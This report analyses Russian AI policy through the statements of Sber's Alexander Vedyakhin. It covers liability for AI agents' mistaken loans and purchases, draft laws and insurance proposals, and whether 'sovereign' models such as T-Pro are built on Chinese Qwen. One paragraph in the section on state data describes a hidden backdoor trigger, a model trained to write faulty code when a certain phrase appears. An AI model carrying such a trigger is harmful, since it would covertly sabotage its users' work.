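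Now suppose the agent wrongly refuses the loan, and the financially sound furniture maker loses a large order because it cannot buy timber. The company bears the whole loss, though it did nothing wrong. A bank is generally free to choose its borrowers, so to claim against it before a contract exists, the company would have to show something like negotiation in bad faith. If the bank had already signed, Article 821 of the Civil Code would let it withhold the money only where circumstances clearly showed that the borrower would not repay on time. The company has no contract with the developer, so it would need to prove that the developer unlawfully caused its loss, which would be very difficult without access to the model. The personal data law's limit on automated decisions protects individuals, not companies.

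Present law therefore deals reasonably well with loans Sber should not have made, but badly with loans it wrongly refused. When an agent lends too freely, the bank itself bears the loss, which helps explain why lending could be automated early. Fear of liability better explains caution about automation in hospitals and factories, where the person hurt is usually somebody else.

Unlike the loan, shopping agents raise the question of who is bound by a purchase the agent had no authority to make. If a human representative exceeds their authority, Article 183 of the Civil Code treats the deal as the representative's own unless the person they represent approves it. An AI agent told to buy 50 chairs that orders 500 cannot become the buyer of the other 450.

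### What it means for AI to "answer for the result"

Vedyakhin described the real challenge of the coming years as a move from "AI helps to make a decision" to "AI makes the decision and answers for the result" in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI system cannot literally answer for a result, because it has no legal personality, owns nothing and cannot pay compensation. Making it answerable would also contradict the Alliance's own ethics code, under which a person or company must always answer for what a system causes.

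The phrase could mean that the company running the agent promises to pay for its errors without first arguing about whose fault they were. That would be a substantial commitment, which customers would probably welcome. It could also mean only that the company measures an agent by its results and reduces its authority to nothing when they are poor, which is good management but would not compensate the furniture maker.

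Vedyakhin did not choose between these meanings in Shanghai or say who should pay. He returned to the subject of mistaken orders in the December interview with Kommersant. In an interview of 26 November, Vedomosti's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), he predicted that agents may soon become familiar "participants in deals", especially between companies. Agents already are participants in the everyday sense, but a participant in law has rights and debts, which somebody has to hold for the agent.

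### Proposals for dividing liability

Oleg Kipkaev heads the department of the Prosecutor General's Office that supervises compliance with IT law. At a round table in the upper house of parliament on 29 September 2026, he said that AI itself bears no liability, so the law must separate the responsibilities of the developer, the organisation that introduced the system and the person who used its output. According to Литвинов's *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* (2026), he also warned against making a person formally answerable for a decision they have no real power to change. A law that followed this advice would not let a company satisfy a demand for human oversight by having an employee click "approve" several hundred times a day.

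Like Vedyakhin, Kipkaev wants stricter treatment where more is at stake. He contrasted finding a document or drafting a text with assessing a person or influencing payments and permits. But he also asks whether somebody can check the system's conclusion and disagree with it, and nobody was in a position to do that before the decision on Sber's autonomous loan.

According to Балабанова's *Нейросети в медицине и банках* (2026), Sheikin said in October that legislators would divide liability for AI errors, including those in banking, among creators, manufacturers and users. He also said that people would be able to demand that a human make the final decision. Law 243-FZ, passed three months earlier, contains no such right, so he was promising future legislation.

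The expert draft law "On the safe use of artificial intelligence systems", published in October 2026, would help keep it. As Bobrov describes it, the draft adds requirements for the makers and operators of AI systems and rules for dividing liability. It would create a register of trusted systems, let users refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases and require human review of significant decisions. Sber would then need staff who could overturn an agent's refusal, even if no employee took part in the first decision. Karpovich describes these as measures to protect citizens, so a company such as the furniture maker might not be able to use them. The draft has no official standing yet.

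Technology executives questioned how well any such law could work. Denis Astafyev of SharesPro pointed out that one company builds a base model, another adapts it and a user acts on the result, so an error can enter at any stage. He accepted that using AI does not release people and companies from responsibility, but objected to blaming the developer automatically. Roman Kazykhanov of the marketing group Kokoc doubted that legislators could foresee every risk, because models already behave in ways their developers don't expect. That is a good reason to avoid a long list of forbidden behaviours and to settle in advance who pays for unforeseen harm.

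Insurance could compensate a victim before the companies involved resolve their dispute. Garant's *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ* (2026) reports that experts at a conference in Kazan on 31 October proposed compulsory insurance for owners of AI systems. In his AI Journey speech, Putin proposed "liability insurance instruments" for both the developer and the service that uses the system, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нужно разработать правовые нормы для ИИ-агентов* (2026). Insurers would need the same reliability statistics that Vedyakhin wants, and a high premium would be a sign that a company's agent was not ready. But a policy pays for a loss only once somebody is liable for it, so the wrongly refused furniture maker would get nothing until the law gave it a claim.

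The Ministry of Economic Development has the most concrete plan for agents that make purchases. Under its draft strategy for digital platforms, the government would decide how to identify an agent, its operator and the person it acts for, and how to divide liability between them. The ministry wants to test the rules in an experimental legal regime before writing them into law, and a working group plans to produce requirements for outside agents on trading platforms by 2030. Yandex argues that each participant's liability should depend on its function and on how far it can control each stage of a deal. That principle would put nearly all the liability for the autonomous loan on Sber, because the bank controls nearly everything in it.

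Sber and Yandex may gain more than anyone from legal recognition of agents' deals because both own marketplaces, AI models and other services, according to Vedomosti reporting cited in Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026). An e-commerce association wrote to the prime minister on 1 December asking for safeguards against that kind of advantage. It wants all sellers to have equal access to buyers, and agents to be required to disclose any commercial interest in what they recommend, Николаев (2026) reported in *Ассоциация электронной торговли предложила разработать правила работы ИИ-агентов*.

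Vedyakhin's association, the AI Alliance, will help write the first version of the rules. Putin said that digital platforms, banks, business associations and the Alliance should agree on the rules, including limits on what agents may do without a person, and propose them to the government. These organisations understand the technology, and many of them would have to pay under a strict liability rule. Putin did not list borrowers, patients or consumer groups.

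## National AI models and relations with other countries

Vedyakhin calls for Russia to have sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and runs without depending on foreign suppliers. He has argued at different events that foreign models reflect foreign values and contain too little information about Russia, that they could expose state data, and that their suppliers could cut off Russia's access. Russia can address most of these concerns without training a model from scratch.

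### Language and values

At the Eastern Economic Forum in Vladivostok in September 2025, Vedyakhin said that a sovereign country needs a model that understands its language, dialects and culture, and that "none of the global language models meet these requirements". He called ChatGPT a good model but said its values were "different from traditional ones", according to TASS's *Country cannot achieve sovereignty without its own AI model*.

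He has a point about knowledge of Russia, but he overstated it. In its technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex tested several models on questions in Russian. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of them.

| | Yandex, 80 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Yandex, 235 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284 billion parameters |
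|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 86.5 | 86.2 | 83.2 |
| Harder factual questions | 67.9 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| School literature | 73.8 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Law | 49.6 | 46.5 | 40.5 |

The Chinese model does worst, but on the factual questions it is only about three points behind. The model in the middle column is more of a problem for Vedyakhin. Yandex made it by taking a model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and training it further on several trillion tokens (pieces of words), with an emphasis on Russian. It answers questions about Russia nearly as well as the model Yandex trained from scratch. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models differ in size and age and Yandex wrote the tests. Still, it suggests that a model's knowledge of Russia depends mainly on how its developer trains it, and a developer can train a foreign model too.

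Values are harder to test. Developers shape how a model answers moral and political questions largely in the last stages of training. A Russian company can redo those stages on a foreign model, although some of the original developer's choices may survive. Vedyakhin's example was American, but a Chinese model also reflects the rules of its own government. "Traditional values" is a phrase from Russian state policy. A model that passes an official check on them has the values that officials approve, which its users may not share.

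### State data and security of supply

Vedyakhin told Reuters at Sberbank's AI Journey conference in November 2025 that uploading confidential information into a foreign model was "simply prohibited" and that only Russian models should handle state data (Bryanski, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners*).

This makes sense for a chatbot that runs on servers abroad, but not for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. If a ministry installs Qwen on its own servers in Moscow, with no outside connection, its developer, Alibaba, never sees the documents. Confidentiality depends on where a model runs and what it is connected to, not on the nationality of the people who trained it. Russian customers can also use Qwen, OpenAI's open models and Google's Gemma without installing them, because Yandex Cloud's *Yandex AI Studio*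 offers them alongside Yandex's own models.

The risk of tampering is a better argument for a Russian model. Arseny Shcheltsin, head of the organisation Digital Platforms, said in July 2026 that open-source code may contain loopholes through which its owner could manipulate it. He concluded that critical tasks, including defence, need full independence, according to Мулько's *Эксперт рассказал, чем суверенный ИИ отличается от национального* (2026). The risk may be greater for models than for ordinary code, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads a program. Someone could train a model to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appears, and the buyer might never find out. This is a good reason to keep foreign models out of air defence systems, but a much weaker one to keep them out of homework helpers. Vedyakhin's list of sensitive areas nevertheless includes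 education, along with healthcare and online public services.

The third reason is security of supply. In Shanghai in July 2026, the Chinese outlet Sina asked Vedyakhin what would happen if Russia lost access to Chinese models. He answered that Russia had prepared by building its own, and that "this is not about isolation; it is about technological resilience", according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026).

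A foreign company can switch off an online service overnight, but once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, it can only withhold the next version. That would hurt, because models go out of date within months, but a country with its own engineers could carry on alone. Russia therefore has good reason to keep the ability to train a model, even if most of its companies use something else. *Суверенитет без изоляции* (2026), a September column in Vedomosti, also argued for combining Russian models with access to foreign ones.

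### The "nuclear club"

Vedyakhin told Reuters in November 2025 that "AI is like a nuclear project" and that a new "nuclear club" was forming of countries that have their own national language model. He counted Russia among seven countries with home-grown AI. He said Russia must have at least two or three original models rather than "retrained foreign models".

The comparison with nuclear technology is partly accurate. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and electricity, so few countries can do it. It also takes advanced chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce and subject to export controls. Armies want the technology, and countries without their own model may come to depend on those that have one.

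Unlike nuclear warheads, open-weight AI models can be downloaded. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest and best open-weight model, and Alibaba followed with the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). A country that has never trained a model can have one of these running within weeks.

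Running an open-weight model still takes hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.8-Max fill 2.4 terabytes, so just holding them takes 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A university could afford that, but serving a whole country would take far more. Computing power therefore stays scarce even though open weights make the model cheap to get. If there is a club, chips may matter more for membership than a national model does, and chips are where Russia is weakest.

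The comparison also fails because a bomb built in the 1960s would still frighten people, while a language model from 2023 is of little use today. A country with a national model has to keep replacing it, at growing expense, to get the influence Vedyakhin describes.

Vedyakhin told Reuters that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing power, especially under Western sanctions, and that the gap was likely to grow. He also warned against "overheated hype" about spending on AI infrastructure, because at current levels of energy use the returns were "either very distant or not visible at all". He said Russia was immune to an AI bubble because its own investment was not excessive.

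These views are hard to reconcile. Governments did not build nuclear weapons for the return on investment, and if AI gave the leading countries that kind of power, a distant payback would be a poor reason to limit spending. The warning about spending is sensible for a bank, whose hardware may be obsolete before it has paid for itself. It is also convenient for a company that cannot freely buy the best chips. Russia is not fully immune to a crash elsewhere, because Russian developers rely on models that foreign companies give away, and a company short of money might stop doing so.

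### Where the Russian models came from

Vedyakhin told Sina that the AI Alliance's member companies had from the beginning built their language models "as a sovereign stack, independent of external suppliers". According to the Alliance's release of the interview, he highlighted open-source projects, including YandexGPT 5 Lite and T-Bank's T-Lite and T-Pro, as evidence of a mature Russian industry.

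T-Lite and T-Pro are counterexamples to the claim, because both are built on Qwen models. T-Bank's technology company, T-Tech, describes the first T-Pro as "built upon the Qwen 2.5 model family" in *T-pro-it-1.0*, the page that accompanies the download. T-Tech's *T-pro-it-2.0-FP8* says the second version uses Qwen 3. For the smaller model, T-Lite, the repository for T-Tech's *T-lite-it-1.0* is tagged "qwen2", and FriendliAI's *T-lite-it-2.1* describes the newer version as built on Qwen 3.

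T-Tech did substantial work of its own. To make the first T-Pro, it trained Qwen on another 140 billion tokens, much of it Russian text. For the second, it replaced 34,000 little-used entries in Qwen's vocabulary with Cyrillic ones. This raised the share of Russian words split into only one or two tokens from 38 to 60 per cent, which makes the model more efficient in Russian. But most of T-Pro's training took place at Alibaba. For comparison, Yandex used 17.5 trillion tokens in the general training of the model it built from scratch, 125 times as many as T-Tech added to Qwen.

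The second T-Pro also depends on Alibaba for some of its training data. According to *T-pro 2.0* (2025), T-Tech's paper on the model, a much larger Qwen model rewrote all the answers in one stage of the training data. In a later stage, T-Tech chose from answers that Qwen and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had written.

Two of the models on the Alliance's list are retrained foreign models, a kind Vedyakhin had said eight months earlier was not good enough for sensitive uses. The law is less strict than he was, because it allows a "national" model to contain foreign components. Senator Artem Sheikin presented this as an opportunity for developers, according to Мулько's *Сенатор рассказал, чем национальный ИИ отличается от суверенного* (2026). Vedyakhin could have made the same case for T-Pro, a useful Russian product, but he could not truthfully have called it independent of outside suppliers.

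YandexGPT 5 Lite is a better example. Yandex trained it from scratch, according to Featherless' *YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B-instruct Overview*, and T-Tech's paper also treats it as an original model. But it is small, with 8 billion parameters. Yandex built Alice AI LLM, the much larger model it introduced in October 2025, from Qwen. On 21 September 2026, two months after Vedyakhin's interview, the company released an 80-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch, which Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026) calls experimental. "From the very beginning" was therefore wrong about Yandex too, although the company has since moved in the direction he described.

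Sber's own model supports Vedyakhin best. The page for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* describes a custom design with 432 billion parameters and offers Sber's base model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. It does not explicitly say that Sber trained the model from scratch, but publishing checkpoints makes it easier for outsiders to look for borrowed weights. T-Tech, a competitor, also lists GigaChat among the systems whose developers did their own Russian-centred training. The design uses foreign ideas, including a memory-saving method that DeepSeek introduced, but AI companies routinely borrow published ideas.

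In 2025, a hospital that followed Vedyakhin's rule might have had to turn down the better assistant because of where it came from. When T-Tech tested models that year on a set of difficult requests in Russian, T-pro 2.0 scored 91.1 and Sber's GigaChat 2 Max scored 61.4. On MERA, a broader Russian test, the two were almost level. These are T-Tech's own results, and Sber has released much better models since.

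### How far behind

Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI at Sber, estimated on 9 October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and about twelve months behind the best American ones. He called the lag "not fatal" and attributed it mainly to access to advanced chips, according to Фещук's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026). Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, and Yandex's Alexander Krainov had acknowledged the lag ten days earlier, as BFM.ru reported in *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026).

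Vedyakhin had estimated in December 2024 that Russia was six to nine months behind both countries. If both estimates are right, Russia has kept pace with China and fallen further behind the United States. However, neither man explained how he measured the lag, and a twelve-month lag is a larger gap in capability when models are improving faster.

Sber's published scores fit the estimate fairly well. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averages 60.1 across 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. It does much worse on one test of command-line work, scoring 13.5 against 29.2. On the same page, Sber compares its base model with a DeepSeek V4 model, so V4 was already out by then.

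Frolov saw an advantage in the delay, because developers who come second can optimise and spend far less. He thought Sber did things perhaps 100 times more cheaply, though he gave no figures to support this. Vedyakhin went further in December 2026, saying that Russia had learned to make sovereign AI because of restrictions, a remark Kommersant used for its headline. Sanctions may well have taught Russian engineers to economise, but by Frolov's account they have also slowed the engineers down. Developers who come second also save money only as long as the leaders publish what they do.

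Chips are also the part of the "sovereign stack" for which Russia depends most on foreigners, even if it owns the data centres that house them. Vedyakhin told Sina that Russia's resilience rested partly on its own computing power. But T-Tech ran its public demonstration of T-pro 2.0 on H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and Frolov says that Americans have in effect monopolised the advanced chips Russia needs.

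### China's export rules

Vedyakhin predicted in July 2026 that Russia would not be completely cut off from Chinese models and that "access may simply become more regulated". On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

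The forecast looks good so far. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so T-Bank could keep using the Qwen models it has. It also does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese company would face controls on deploying a restricted model overseas, for example by installing it in a Russian data centre.

This is awkward for the customers Vedyakhin worries about. A Russian ministry cannot send confidential files to a server in China, so it cannot use the unrestricted route. It would need the model on its own machines, and the draft controls that kind of access to the most advanced models. Future open-source exports would still need a licence, though through a simplified process, so the next T-Pro could depend on a decision in Beijing. This supports Vedyakhin's argument about supply better than anything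 he said in Shanghai, and it also shows how exposed some of the Alliance's own members are.

### The AI Alliance abroad

Russia has sought international partnerships in AI as well as building its own models. At the AI Journey conference in December 2024, Putin announced the AI Alliance Network, an international group of AI associations and development institutions from BRICS countries (including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and other interested states. Three weeks later, Reuters reported that he had told the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. In February 2025, Vedyakhin told Reuters that Sber planned joint research with Chinese scientists.

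Such a network can help members share research and sell products in each other's countries, but associations cannot bind governments. The international version of the Alliance's ethics code cannot bind them either. Both give Russia partners abroad while requiring little of it.

Vedyakhin has been vague about global rules. He told Sina that any country with cutting-edge AI would sooner or later ask how to protect it and "formulate the rules of the game", but he did not say who should write them. The BRICS leaders were clearer in July 2025, when their statement on AI governance gave the United Nations the central role. In the Reuters interview, Vedyakhin used his nuclear comparison to talk about influence rather than global rules like the treaties and inspections that the nuclear powers eventually accepted.

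Sanctions narrow Sber's choice of partners. The United States sanctioned Vedyakhin personally on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and imposed full blocking sanctions on Sberbank that April. The US sanctions bar Americans from doing business with either. The European Union cut the bank off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and froze its assets the same year. In June 2024 the US Treasury widened its rules so that foreign banks risked sanctions if they handled significant transactions for Sber, which gave even Chinese and Indian partners a reason to be careful.

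Joint papers and ethics codes require little money to move across borders, so they are easier for Sber than buying chips or selling software. Publishing model weights is easier still, and Sber distributes those of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra through Hugging Face, an American company.
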